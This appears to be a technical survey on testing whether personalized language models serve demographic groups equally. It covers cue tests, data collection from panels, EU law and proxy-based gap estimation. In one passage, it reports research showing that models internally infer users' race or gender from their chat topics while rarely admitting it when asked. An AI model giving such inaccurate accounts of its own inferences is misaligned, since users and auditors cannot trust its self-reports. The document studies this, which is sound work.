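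Some conclusions depended entirely on which cue was used. Models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older users, but only when the prompt stated their age. On personal disputes and political writing, Black personas tended to get higher scores than white ones when the cues were real chats, and lower scores when the prompt stated their race. Stated identities may have such a strong effect because a model treats them as a request to personalize, even when they are irrelevant to the question.

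The results for earlier chats come from only five conversations per persona, and the researchers did not control their topics. A significant difference between Black and white personas could therefore reflect what a few people happened to discuss. One version of Tonneau and colleagues' chat cue avoided much of this problem by comparing conversations that began with the same message.

Although their main correlations differ, both studies found little difference between groups when names were the only cue and more when identities were stated. Both also found that the choice of cue can change the conclusion. The studies are not fully independent, because both took questions from the same advice benchmark and conversations from PRISM, a set of chats whose participants reported their own demographics.

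Both papers recommend using several cues, and Tonneau and colleagues add that testers should report the results for each cue separately instead of averaging them. Which cues count most should depend on the product being tested. A stated race matters for an assistant that saves such facts in its memory, but testing with one would probably exaggerate group differences for an assistant that stores only past emails.

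### Signals in earlier conversations

A user's writing history is itself a demographic cue, since its topics may suggest the user's age or gender. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tested this with 14,000 simulated conversations in which users asked about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some conversations contained only neutral items, such as bread, while others contained items that people stereotypically associate with a group, such as beer with men.

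The researchers tested three models from 2024 and early 2025 with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a user characteristic from a model's internal numbers. After six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics, the probe for Gemma 2 classified 98.8% of users as Asian, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. When users asked the models directly about their own race or gender, the answers named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. Asking a model what it has inferred can therefore wrongly suggest that it has not inferred a user's race or gender.

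Even when users stated their gender, the probe for Llama 3.1 put them in the wrong group up to 38.6% of the time if they then discussed interests associated with another gender. The researchers could largely correct this by adjusting the model's internal numbers toward the stated group. The method worked less well for users who had not stated their group, as is usual with a writing history.

Real conversations are less stereotyped than these. In the later *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) placed advice questions after more than 34,000 real chats by people who had reported their demographics. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B.

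Even where group differences were significant, they were small. The average salary gap between the two most different groups was $342, and the largest was $883. On yes-or-no questions, the most different groups got different answers to at most two in 50 questions. Individual conversations had a much larger effect and could change the recommended salary by up to $20,000.

The best predictor of the advice was the subject of the earlier chat. Gemma's salary recommendations for two users who had discussed different subjects differed by an average of $1,677 if the users belonged to the same group and $1,681 if they didn't. For users who had discussed the same subject, the averages were $1,483 and $1,508. Sharing a subject therefore reduced the difference by more than $170, while sharing a group reduced it by at most $25.

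However, different groups tend to discuss different subjects. Younger people more often talked about looking for work, and the models recommended lower salaries after those chats. The salary question already contained everything relevant to pay, so the reduction was unjustified whatever its cause, and it affected younger people more often. A test that only swaps names would miss this effect because both versions of the prompt would contain the same chat.

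Single chats may also understate how much a model can infer about someone from a long history. When Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, guessed people's characteristics from one PRISM conversation, it did better than always guessing the largest group on only two of seven, gender and English proficiency. An older model given people's longer ChatGPT histories, as described earlier, inferred gender and country much better than always guessing the largest group would have.

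### What cue tests miss in a writing history

Cue tests show whether a model reacts to a signal of group membership when the request stays the same. They say little about people who make different requests. Let $p_A(x)$ be the share of group A's requests that are of kind $x$, and $m_A(x)$ the group's average score on them, with the same notation for group B. The gap between the groups' overall averages is then

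$$\sum_x p_A(x)\,\big[m_A(x) - m_B(x)\big] \;+\; \sum_x \big[p_A(x) - p_B(x)\big]\,m_B(x)$$

The first sum measures differences between groups in results on the same kind of request, and the second measures differences in the mix of requests. Suppose a system scores 0.60 on emails and 0.45 on reports for everyone. If emails make up 80% of one group's requests and 20% of the other's, the groups average 0.57 and 0.48, but a cue test would find no gap. A cue test also misses part of the first sum, because real groups differ in style and history even when they ask for the same thing.

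Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) make a similar objection in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*. They add that a model can get a perfect score on a cue test by ignoring group membership, even if it does badly on the questions that one group usually asks. Their alternative is to compare average scores on each group's own material.

In one test, eight reward models, which developers use to score answers during training, each scored 2,000 research abstracts from each of eight academic fields. All eight gave some fields significantly higher scores than others. This shows unfairness only if the abstracts in every field are equally good, which is hard to check. Differences in scores between physicists and economists are also little evidence of how the models treat people of different races or ages.

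An assessor who lacks real users from a group could ask a model to rate answers as a member of that group would, for example as a Black reader. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared ratings of this kind from 23 open models with real people's ratings of the same texts for politeness, intimacy or offensiveness. Without a demographic profile, the models' ratings agreed most with those of white, college-educated raters. Adding a profile moved the models' ratings closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, especially on offensiveness.

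Cues can still answer a narrower question about writing histories, namely whether the same history helps less when the prompt signals a particular group. LaMP suits this because it records what each person actually wrote, so the target doesn't change with the cue. The test needs four runs for each request, with and without the user profile $P$ under each cue. If $s$ is the score, the difference in personalization gain is

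$$\Delta G(x) = \big[s(x, P, c_A) - s(x, c_A)\big] - \big[s(x, P, c_B) - s(x, c_B)\big]$$

The cue in these tests should be a name or a demographic statement. Rewriting the person's history in another dialect would change the style the model has to reproduce, so their original text would no longer be a fair target. A name can contradict the profile, as when testers give a typically male name to someone whose reviews describe her pregnancy. Testers should look for such conflicts before interpreting a gap between groups.

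This design still gives both groups the same histories, but real histories differ in length as well as content. If people in one group typically have 200 past texts and people in another have 20, the second group may gain less from personalization even if the model ignores every demographic cue. Measuring that difference requires histories from people whose groups are known.

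## Obtaining demographic data from real users

Asking people is usually the most accurate way to learn which demographic group they belong to. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) points out that asking also tends to leave the most missing answers, because many people won't share sensitive facts without a good reason. An assessor can ask a product's existing users, pay a panel of volunteers, have a separate organization hold the answers, or use a dataset whose creators have already asked.

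| Approach | Main cost | Who is likely to be missing | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask existing users | little money, but perhaps some loss of trust | people who distrust the company | the company reuses the answers, for example in advertising |
| Pay a panel | participants' time | people who don't do paid online tasks or won't hand over private texts | the panel differs from the product's real users |
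| Have a separate body hold the answers | a contract and secure record-keeping | people who trust neither organization | someone works out a person's group from the reported averages |
| Use an existing dataset | almost nothing | anyone unlike the original participants | the texts don't suit the test, or the consent doesn't cover it |

### Asking users, panels and outside bodies

Existing users are the people the product serves, and the company already has their histories. But many companies expect customers to find questions about race or religion suspicious. Andrus and Villeneuve think legal risk and the work of explaining the questions' purpose together deter most companies. Song and colleagues noted in 2025 that providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic had no public datasets of prompts with demographic data.

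A low response rate can also distort the result. Suppose 30% of users answer, and their average personalization gain is 0.050, while everyone else's is 0.020. The true average is 0.029, so using only the people who answered would overstate it by 72%. The company can detect this by comparing the gains of users who did and didn't answer, which doesn't require demographic data, but it can't check whether the people who declined come mostly from one demographic group.

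Using a paid panel avoids questioning customers but costs more. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, paid 1,500 people £9 an hour to answer a survey and chat with 21 language models. The task took 70 minutes on average, so pay came to about £15,750, before fees and staff time. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, paid $28 to $90 an hour for a similar task, depending on the person's country and education.

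Panel members may differ from a product's users even when their ages and ethnic groups match the census. All the PRISM participants came from one recruitment website, which could supply census-matched samples only for the UK and the US. Some participants may also submit AI-written text, which would spoil a test of personal style. Kirk and colleagues checked 100 texts by hand and judged all of them human-written, but they collected those texts in late 2023. A panel recruited today would probably submit more AI-written text.

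If a separate body holds the demographic answers, the company never needs to see them. Each participant gets a random number, and the body stores the answers under those numbers. The company runs the test and sends the body each participant's number and score. The body then returns only the average score for each demographic group.

Even averages can reveal someone's group. Suppose a group of 20 has an average gain of 0.040, and after one person withdraws, the other 19 average 0.038. The missing person's gain was 20 × 0.040 − 19 × 0.038 = 0.078. The company has everyone's gains, so it could look up whose was 0.078 and learn which group that person belongs to. The body should therefore refuse to report on small groups, or more than once on groups that differ by only a few people.

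### Datasets that already have demographic fields

The PRISM survey asked about age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, marital status, English proficiency, and countries of birth and residence. Every question had a "Prefer not to say" option. Participants described their ethnicity in their own words, which produced 264 different descriptions. GPT-4 Turbo sorted these into broader groups but made mistakes, such as classifying people who wrote "American" as white, so two researchers checked every label.

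Community Alignment, a dataset by Zhang and colleagues, covers more languages and has more data per person. Participants chose the best of four answers to each prompt, and two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

*Beyond Demographics* (2025) introduced DEMO, which combines five collections of ratings by people who reported their gender, age, race and education. Occhipinti and colleagues used three of the five for their work on demographic prompts. *MTPA* (Tehenan, Chamoun and Vlachos, 2025) instead built detailed profiles of real people from their answers to three large surveys: the World Values Survey, the European Values Study and the US General Social Survey.

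| Dataset | People | Demographic fields | Countries | What each person supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | the ten listed above | born in 75 countries | about 18 short prompts, with ratings of the answers |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | age, gender and ethnicity | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | a median of 26 conversations and 67 choices between answers |
| DEMO, three parts | 971 | gender, age, race, education | mainly the US | about 45 ratings of other people's tweets, comments or emails |
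| MTPA | respondents to three surveys | demographics, beliefs and values | many | survey answers, not writing |

None of these datasets contains a long writing history for each person. PRISM prompts average 13 words, and a typical participant wrote about 390 words in all, including comments on the conversations. By comparison, the average product-review profile in LaMP holds about 188 reviews. Community Alignment participants wrote more, but mostly follow-up questions to a chatbot. Tonneau and colleagues used PRISM and Community Alignment to supply earlier chats, placing a single conversation before each request.

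The existing data are more useful for tasks where a model predicts a choice or a rating, as in LaMP's star-rating task. A tester could give a model 40 of a person's earlier choices from Community Alignment, have it predict the next one, and compare the personalization gain across groups. *Beyond Demographics* provides some evidence that such histories help. Training a model on people's demographics did little to improve its predictions of their individual ratings, while training it on their earlier ratings helped considerably. A demographic field is therefore more useful for checking a system's results than for personalizing them.

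These tests can only detect preferences that people had a chance to express. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that the English answers of 21 models matched only 41% of people's value preferences. In 60% to 80% of cases, none of a model's four answers leaned toward traditional values, and the same was true of answers that put economic and physical security first. PRISM collected its answers in the usual way, so it may understate differences between groups. For Community Alignment, the researchers told a model to write several answers reflecting diverse values, which greatly improved what other models could learn from people's choices.

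An older source is better suited to testing writing style. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) draws on a collection of blogs that Jonathan Schler and colleagues published in 2006. It covers about 19,000 bloggers, who averaged 35 posts each and gave their age and gender in their profiles. A tester could have a model write a post from a neutral summary, with and without the blogger's earlier posts, and compare how much those posts improve the results for men and for women. But the posts date from 2004 or earlier, there is no field for race or first language, and none of the bloggers, more than 8,000 of whom were aged 13 to 17, agreed to this use.

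Zaman and Garimella studied donated ChatGPT histories, which averaged about 169 conversations per donor and are a better match for an assistant's memory. But these histories are too private to share easily with outside assessors, so most assessors would have to collect their own.

### Why invented people don't fill the gap

A developer could have a model invent a 60-year-old Black nurse and write 200 emails as her. The emails would reflect what the model associates with such a person, and a real nurse of the same age and race might write quite differently. A test that used these emails would measure how well a system serves the model's stereotype.

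Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) tested how closely two open models could imitate real US respondents to the World Values Survey. They gave the models the respondents' demographic details and compared the models' answers with the survey responses, covering more than 70,000 answers. The details did not clearly improve the match overall and in many cases made it worse.

Newer models have a similar problem. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models on 101 questions from the same survey. Mentioning a country often changed the answers substantially, but not always toward those of people who live there. These studies cover opinions rather than writing style, but they give little reason to trust a model's imitation of a group.

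Long invented histories have the same weakness. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) pairs 1,936 requests with histories of up to 500 conversations, some of which hint at the user's age, religion or location. Each history combines public chat logs with model-written conversations, so no single person wrote it. LUCid can show whether a system notices that a user is a teenager, but not whether it works well for real teenagers.

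### The arguments for and against collecting

The main argument for collecting demographic data is that nobody can demonstrate or correct a harm without measuring it. Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 people involved in algorithmic fairness, most of them at technology companies, for *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2021). Almost all described access to demographic data as a significant barrier. Their companies usually had customers' age and gender but, outside employment, health care and some financial services, rarely their race. One product manager said, "Every time we do one of these assessments, people ask, 'Where's race?'" The interviews show that data is missing but not that collecting it is always worth the risk, since people who do this work would naturally want more data.

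In a simulation, Kirk and colleagues let 100 randomly drawn people choose one language model for everyone in their US sample. When all 100 were white, the choice tended to look better for the sample as a whole than when the 100 represented the population. But it was worse for people who were not white. The average hid this difference, and nobody could have found it without data on ethnicity.

Andrus and Villeneuve warn that collecting demographic data can harm the people it is supposed to help, though they don't oppose all collection. A record of someone's background can expose them to discrimination or, in the worst cases, to detention or deportation. Some people don't fit the available categories. A company may also reuse the answers in ways people didn't expect. Andrus and Villeneuve cite a survey in which most Facebook users disliked the idea of sensitive characteristics determining what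 they saw.

A small panel addresses some of these objections. It creates far less sensitive data than recording demographics on every customer's account, participants can describe themselves in their own words, and a separate body can hold the answers so that the advertising department has no access to them. Advocates of collection can also argue that leaving race out doesn't make a system fair. Andrus and Villeneuve themselves note that systems designed to ignore race have often been as discriminatory as what they replaced.

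Other harms affect whole groups, and individual consent does not prevent them. Collection can normalize surveillance of a community, and the company usually decides which differences between groups count as unfair. The company could let members of these groups help choose the tests, but that gives them little power if it ignores the results. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they could ask participants for their views but could not give them control over the models companies release. The case for collection is therefore much stronger when a company commits in advance to act on differences above a stated size.

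### What the law allows

In the EU, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organizations from processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories are racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. Age, gender and first language are not on the list, although a first language can suggest ethnic origin. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the ban also covers data that indirectly reveal information in the special categories, so it probably applies to some writing histories.

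One exception to the GDPR's ban on processing special categories of data is explicit consent, which researchers can get from a paid panel. Another is substantial public interest, but only where EU or national law provides for it. The EU's AI Act does so for bias testing. In its original form, Article 10(5) let developers of high-risk AI systems process this data to detect and correct bias. This covered systems that screen job applicants, for example, but not ordinary writing assistants.

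That changed on July 27, 2026, when the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force. It moved the permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to developers of other AI systems and models, and to organizations that use AI systems. The stated reason is that biased tools outside the high-risk category can also restrict people's rights. National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities had asked lawmakers to keep the permission narrow and limit it to what is strictly necessary. The final text keeps the words "strictly necessary".

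For systems that are not high-risk, the suspected bias must also be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Recommending lower salaries to users from one ethnic group would probably meet this test, but writing slightly worse headlines for them might not. Article 4a gives particular weight to systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, which includes assistants that remember their own answers.

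The conditions, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out in full, limit how a company can run the test. It must:

- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job, and record why;
- limit reuse of the data, and protect it with strong security and pseudonyms;
- control and document who has access;
- keep the data from other parties;
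- delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

A company would therefore probably have to explain why a test with demographic cues isn't enough. It could point out that such tests give different results depending on the cue and miss real differences in people's histories. The condition on other parties appears to rule out sending customers' recorded ethnicity to an outside model provider or auditor under this permission. A panel that relies on explicit consent has more freedom to share data, provided that participants agree to each recipient. Article 4a doesn't require anyone to test for bias in systems that are not high-risk.

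The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 9, and the rules vary by industry. Mortgage lenders must ask applicants about their race, ethnicity and sex, but credit card issuers generally may not ask applicants about race. Andrus and colleagues cite a review of US law on employment, credit and health care that found "few clear, generally accepted principles" on when companies should collect such data. A company that offers a writing assistant can usually ask American users about their race, although several states require consent. Most of the people Andrus and colleagues interviewed worked in the US, but their legal teams often followed GDPR-style rules anyway.

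### A worked plan for a panel

Suppose a company in Ireland offers an assistant that drafts emails in English. The company wants to know whether personalization helps people equally, whatever their first language or ethnic group. It hires a university research center to recruit a panel of 800 adults, 200 from each of four broad ethnic groups. About half have a first language other than English.

The center asks for each participant's age bracket, gender, first language and ethnicity. Participants can choose an ethnic group and also describe their ethnicity in their own words. The center doesn't ask about religion, health or politics, because the company doesn't plan to compare results by those categories.

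Each participant supplies at least ten emails that they wrote without AI help and that say little about other people. The minimum is low because a higher one would exclude occasional writers, as LaMP's selection rules do. The five newest emails are the test items, and the rest form the user profile. Participants also write a one-sentence description of each test email, which is used as the request to the model. The company runs the model on its own servers, so no outside provider receives the emails. If the work takes 90 minutes and pays €20 an hour, paying participants will cost €24,000, and the center's fee is extra.

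The consent form could read:

> We will use the emails you choose to give us to test whether our writing assistant works equally well for different groups of people. The research center will keep your answers about your age, gender, first language and ethnicity, and will not show them to us. You can skip any of these questions and still receive full payment. Neither we nor the research center will use your emails or answers for advertising or to train a model, and we will both delete them by December 31, 2027. You can withdraw at any time before we delete them, though we cannot change averages we have already published. We will publish results only for groups of at least 100 people.
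>
> ☐ I agree to take part in this test.
>
> ☐ I also agree that the research center may use my answer about ethnicity for this test.

The separate box for ethnicity lets people take part without sharing it. PRISM's consent form gave participants only 14 days to withdraw, and Kirk and colleagues then released the pseudonymized data publicly. They still offer to remove a person's entries on request, but they can't recall copies that others have downloaded. The company in this plan publishes no individual records.

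The company stores the emails and scores under random numbers, and the center stores the demographic answers under the same numbers. Names and payment details go in a third file, which only the center's payment staff can open. For each group, the center sends the company the number of people, their average gain and a margin of error.

Testing ends in September 2027, which leaves three months for an auditor to repeat the calculations before the deletion date. After that date, the company keeps only the averages and the testing code. Deleting the rest protects participants, but the company will need a new panel to test a later model.

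The minimum of 100 people per group is partly for privacy, but mainly because smaller groups give uncertain results. If $s$ is the standard deviation of personalization gain between people, the 95% margin of error for the gap between two groups of $n_A$ and $n_B$ people is approximately

$$m = 1.96\, s\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_A} + \frac{1}{n_B}}$$

If $s$ is 0.10, the margin is 0.020 for two groups of 200 people and 0.028 for two groups of 100. With 50 people in each group, it rises to 0.039, which is more than the average gain on LaMP's scholarly titles. A small pilot would give the company a better estimate of $s$ before it chooses the panel's size.

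Combining ethnicity with first language gives eight groups with an average of 100 people each, so some will probably be too small to report. The center should say so rather than merge them into an "Other" category. In PRISM, that category includes both Indigenous people and people who identify as Middle Eastern or Arab, and a reader would learn little about either group from their combined average.

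## Estimating group gaps without demographic records

Recruiting a panel takes time and money, and an assessor testing a system on LaMP can't question the users in the dataset. Without recorded demographics, the assessor can guess which users belong to a group, calculate the range of gaps consistent with the data, or measure how unevenly the benefit of personalization is spread across individual users.

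Each approach can mislead. In *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, a survey of methods for incomplete demographic data, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn that guesses only weakly related to people's real groups can make bias look smaller or larger than it is. The size of the error depends on which people the guesses get wrong.

### Guessing who belongs to a group

A proxy label is a guess at a person's group based on other data. The best-known method in the United States, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines census data on a person's surname and neighborhood to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group. Regulators have used it to check lenders that have no record of applicants' race. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) mentions a car lender's $98 million penalty, which was based partly on BISG.

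An assessor of a personalization system could use names in the same way, or have a language model guess each person's demographic attributes from their writing history. In the earlier experiments on attribute inference, such guesses were fairly accurate for gender and country but much less accurate for age.

Suppose a proxy marks some users as members of a group. Let $p$ be the share of marked users who really are members, and $q$ the share of unmarked users who really are not. Members have an average personalization gain of $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and everyone else has an average of $\mu_{\text{out}}$. If gain is unrelated to the proxy's label within each true group, the averages for marked and unmarked users are

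$$\bar{G}_{\text{marked}} = p\,\mu_{\text{in}} + (1-p)\,\mu_{\text{out}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar{G}_{\text{unmarked}} = (1-q)\,\mu_{\text{in}} + q\,\mu_{\text{out}}$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives

$$\text{observed gap} = (p + q - 1)\times(\mu_{\text{out}} - \mu_{\text{in}}) = (p+q-1)\times\text{true gap}$$

Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) derived the same factor in *Noise-tolerant fair classification* for training fair classifiers on unreliable group labels. They write it as $1-\alpha-\beta$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the shares of wrong labels among marked and unmarked people. When $p + q = 1$, the labels carry no information about the group and the observed gap is zero.

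In an invented case, 250 of 2,500 users belong to a group. The proxy marks 100 members and 25 other people, so $p$ is 100/125, or 0.80. Of the 2,375 people it leaves unmarked, 2,225 are outside the group, so $q$ is about 0.94. If every member gains 0.020 and everyone else gains 0.035, the true gap is 0.015. The factor $p + q - 1$ is about 0.74, so the proxy shows a gap of about 0.011. An assessor who knows $p$ and $q$ can divide by 0.74 to recover the true gap.

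Developers of proxies often report two accuracy figures that don't belong in this formula. These are the share of real members that the proxy marks (100 out of 250, or 40%) and the share of non-members that it leaves unmarked (99%). Using them would give a factor of 0.39 instead of 0.74.

The factor also changes with the size of the group. Suppose the same proxy still marked 40% of members and about 1% of other people, but only 1% of users belonged to the group. Then 27% of the people it marked would be members, and the factor would be 0.26. An assessor therefore can't take $p$ and $q$ from a test on a different population, and needs at least a small sample of the system's own users whose groups are known.

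### When the proxy's errors are related to the gain

The correction works only if marked and unmarked members gain the same amount on average, and marked and unmarked non-members do too. Suppose the 100 marked members gain 0.005 each and the 150 unmarked members gain 0.030 each. The members' average is still 0.020 and the true gap is still 0.015, but the gap measured with the proxy is now about 0.024. Dividing by 0.74 increases the error, raising the estimate to 0.032, more than twice the true gap.

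Text-based proxies are especially likely to have this problem. They identify group members by features of their writing, such as dialect, non-native phrasing or typical topics, and a personalization system may handle those same features badly. If the system imitates standard English well and dialect poorly, the members who use the most dialect will gain least and be easiest to identify. Members who write in standard English will gain almost as much as non-members, but the proxy will classify them as non-members, so the test will compare the worst-served members with everyone else.

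The error can also go the other way. A proxy may mostly identify members who have written a lot, because longer histories provide more evidence. If longer histories also bring larger gains, the marked members might gain 0.030 and the unmarked ones about 0.013. The true gap would again be 0.015, but the proxy estimate would be only 0.003.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with two neighborhoods of 100 people each. In the high-income neighborhood, 70 people belong to an advantaged group and 30 to a disadvantaged one. In the low-income neighborhood, the numbers are reversed. A lender approves everyone in the first neighborhood and no one in the second, so the groups' approval rates are 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 percentage points. A proxy that assigns everyone to their neighborhood's larger group gives rates of 100% and 0%. The formula above would predict an observed gap of 16 points,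 but the observed gap is 100 points because a person's neighborhood determines both their assigned group and the lender's decision.

They found a similar bias in about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 in which applicants had reported their race. Guessing race from the neighborhood's racial makeup exaggerated the gaps in approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones. The size of the error depended heavily on the probability required to assign an applicant to a race. A 50% cutoff excluded 6.5% of applicants as unclassified, and a 90% cutoff excluded 63%. The lower cutoff gave smaller errors, but only because two opposite biases partly canceled out, which might not happen with other data.

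If the concern is that a model treats people worse when it infers that they belong to a group, the right label is their perceived group, even if it doesn't match their identity. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, note that Airbnb measures discrimination on its site by having people judge users' perceived race from names and photos. An assessor should decide in advance whether the test concerns people's actual or perceived group.

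### Using probabilities instead of labels

Many proxies give a probability for each person. Sorting people into "in" and "out" throws some of that information away, so Chen and colleagues propose a weighted estimate. If $b_u$ is the probability that user $u$ belongs to the group and $G_u$ is that user's gain, the two averages are

$$\hat{\mu}_{\text{in}} = \frac{\sum_u b_u G_u}{\sum_u b_u} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat{\mu}_{\text{out}} = \frac{\sum_u (1-b_u)\, G_u}{\sum_u (1-b_u)}$$

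Someone with a 0.8 probability of belonging to a group counts mostly toward that group's average and partly toward the non-members' average. The estimate is correct if members and non-members with the same proxy data gain equally. In the mortgage data, White applicants in most neighborhoods had higher approval rates than their Black or Hispanic neighbors, so the weighted estimate understated the gap.

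That condition holds when the outcome depends only on data that the proxy uses. For example, a model's salary recommendation depends only on its prompt and chance, so a proxy that read the whole prompt and gave accurate probabilities could estimate the average gap in recommended salaries without bias. The same argument doesn't apply to LaMP's writing tasks, because the score compares the model's text with what the person wrote, which isn't in the prompt.

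*Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2023) combines the weighted estimate with a second estimate, the slope of a line fitted to people's gains and probabilities. When a proxy only marks people as in or out of the group, that slope equals the observed gap divided by $p + q - 1$. The table shows both estimates for the three invented cases, each with a true gap of 0.015.

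| Gain of marked members | Gain of unmarked members | Gap between marked and unmarked users | Weighted estimate | Slope estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.004 | 0.015 |
| 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.009 | 0.032 |
| 0.030 | 0.013 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

Elzayn and colleagues prove that the true gap lies between the two estimates if two conditions hold on average. Among people with the same probability, members must gain less than non-members. Within each true group, people with higher probabilities must gain less than people with lower ones. (If both patterns are reversed, the true gap still lies between the estimates, but the weighted one becomes the upper limit.)

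Both conditions hold in the table's second row, and the range of 0.009 to 0.032 contains the true gap. In the third row, the members with higher probabilities gain more, which breaks the second condition, and the range of 0.001 to 0.004 misses the true gap. The assessor could not detect this from the unlabeled data.

Checking the conditions requires a small sample of users whose groups are known, such as panel members. With such a sample, Elzayn and colleagues obtained ranges up to 5.5 times narrower than earlier methods did on US voter data. But a very small sample may not show the direction of either pattern. The probabilities also have to be accurate for the population being tested.

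### The range of possible gaps

An assessor with no labeled sample can still work out which gaps are possible. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) consider an assessor with two datasets. One contains outcomes and proxy data, such as surnames, and the other contains proxy data and people's groups, as a census does. They prove that even unlimited amounts of both generally can't determine the gap, because neither dataset links a person's outcome to that person's group. Without further assumptions, the assessor can only narrow the gap to the range of values consistent with both datasets.

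For a yes-or-no outcome, the calculation is simple. Suppose the outcome is whether a user's results got worse when the system used the profile. Among users with proxy value $z$, let $a_z$ be the share who belong to the group and $r_z$ the share who were made worse off. The share who are both, $h_z$, must satisfy

$$\max(0,\; a_z + r_z - 1) \;\le\; h_z \;\le\; \min(a_z,\; r_z)$$

The overlap can't be larger than either share. If the two shares add up to more than 100%, some people must belong to both.

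In the example of 2,500 users, the profile might make results worse for 40 of the 125 marked users and 475 of the 2,375 unmarked ones. Between 15 and 40 of the 100 group members among the marked users would then be worse off, as would anywhere from none to all of the 150 members among the unmarked users. In total, between 15 and 190 of the 250 members would be worse off, or 6% to 76%. The corresponding rates for everyone else are 22% and 14%, so the group's rate could be anywhere from 16 points lower than other people's to 62 points higher.

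A better proxy narrows the range. Suppose it marks 250 users, including 240 of the 250 members, and that 75 marked users and 440 unmarked users were worse off. Then between 65 and 85 members were worse off, so the group's rate is 6 to 15 percentage points higher than everyone else's. The assessor can conclude that a gap exists without knowing its exact size.

The range is also narrow when the outcome is rare. If only 25 of the 2,500 users were worse off, they could make up at most 10% of the group, and the assessor could calculate this limit without a proxy.

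Kallus and colleagues tested the method on 14,903 mortgage applications, using the applicants' county, income or both as proxy data. Every range contained the true gap, but all were wide and included zero. The method was more informative for a formula that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. In that test, the proxy data were genetic variants closely related to both race and the right dose. The ranges were narrow enough to show differences between racial groups in how often the formula correctly recommended a high dose.

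Text-based proxies will usually be closer to the mortgage case than to the medical one. Personalization gain can also take many values, so the calculation is slightly longer. The assessor sorts the users with each proxy value by gain. The assessor then calculates the gap twice, first assuming that the group's members are the users with the lowest gains within each proxy value, and then assuming that they are the users with the highest. The true gap lies between the two results, apart from sampling error.

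### How many users a test needs

A small group can hide a large gap even if every label is correct. The smallest gap that a test is likely to find is approximately

$$\delta_{\min} = (1.96 + 0.84)\; s\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_A} + \frac{1}{n_B}}$$

This is the panel's margin of error with 0.84 added to the 1.96, and $s$ is again the standard deviation of gain between users. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance (its power) of detecting a gap of this size at the usual 5% significance level.

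LaMP's scholarly-title task has 2,500 test users. If 125 of them belong to a group, and assuming $s$ is 0.12, the smallest detectable gap is about 0.031, which is roughly the average gain on the task. If the system improved titles for everyone else but not for this group, the test would still have about a one-in-five chance of missing the gap.

Label errors make the problem worse. If the 125 people are those the proxy marked in the first invented case, the gap of 0.031 is an observed gap, and the true gap would have to be about 0.042. Finding the true gap of 0.015 in that case would take about 19,500 users with the proxy, but about 5,600 if the assessor knew everyone's group.

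Imana and colleagues found the same weakness in audits of online advertising. An auditor targets two job ads at the same audience and checks whether the platform delivers one of them to relatively more people of one race. The platform reports only totals, so auditors who don't know people's races have to use inferred races to choose the audience. In simulations, audits that didn't account for errors in those inferences missed real differences, especially when the sample or the difference was small. Correcting for the expected error rates let the researchers detect differences that uncorrected audits missed. They also cite a study of Uber users in which estimates based on race proxies were wrong about the size of disparities but could still be useful for finding their direction.

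Testing more requests per person may help more than improving the proxy. Salemi and colleagues used one paper per author in the version of the title task that tests on new people, so each author's measured gain depends heavily on the choice of paper. Suppose authors' true average gains vary with a standard deviation of 0.04 and the rest of the 0.12 comes from variation between papers. Testing ten papers per author would reduce $s$ to about 0.054 and the smallest detectable gap to 0.014. Each author's profile in this task contains about 90 other papers, so an assessor could set several aside as extra test items.

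### Measures that need no groups

An assessor can also measure how unevenly the gain is spread without assigning anyone to a group. Two simple measures are the share of users whom the profile makes worse off, $W$, and the average gain of the worst-served tenth, $T$:

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[G_u < 0] \qquad\text{and}\qquad T = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{u \in L} G_u$$

Here $L$ is the 10% of users with the lowest gains, and $\mathbf{1}[G_u < 0]$ is 1 if user $u$'s gain is negative and 0 otherwise.

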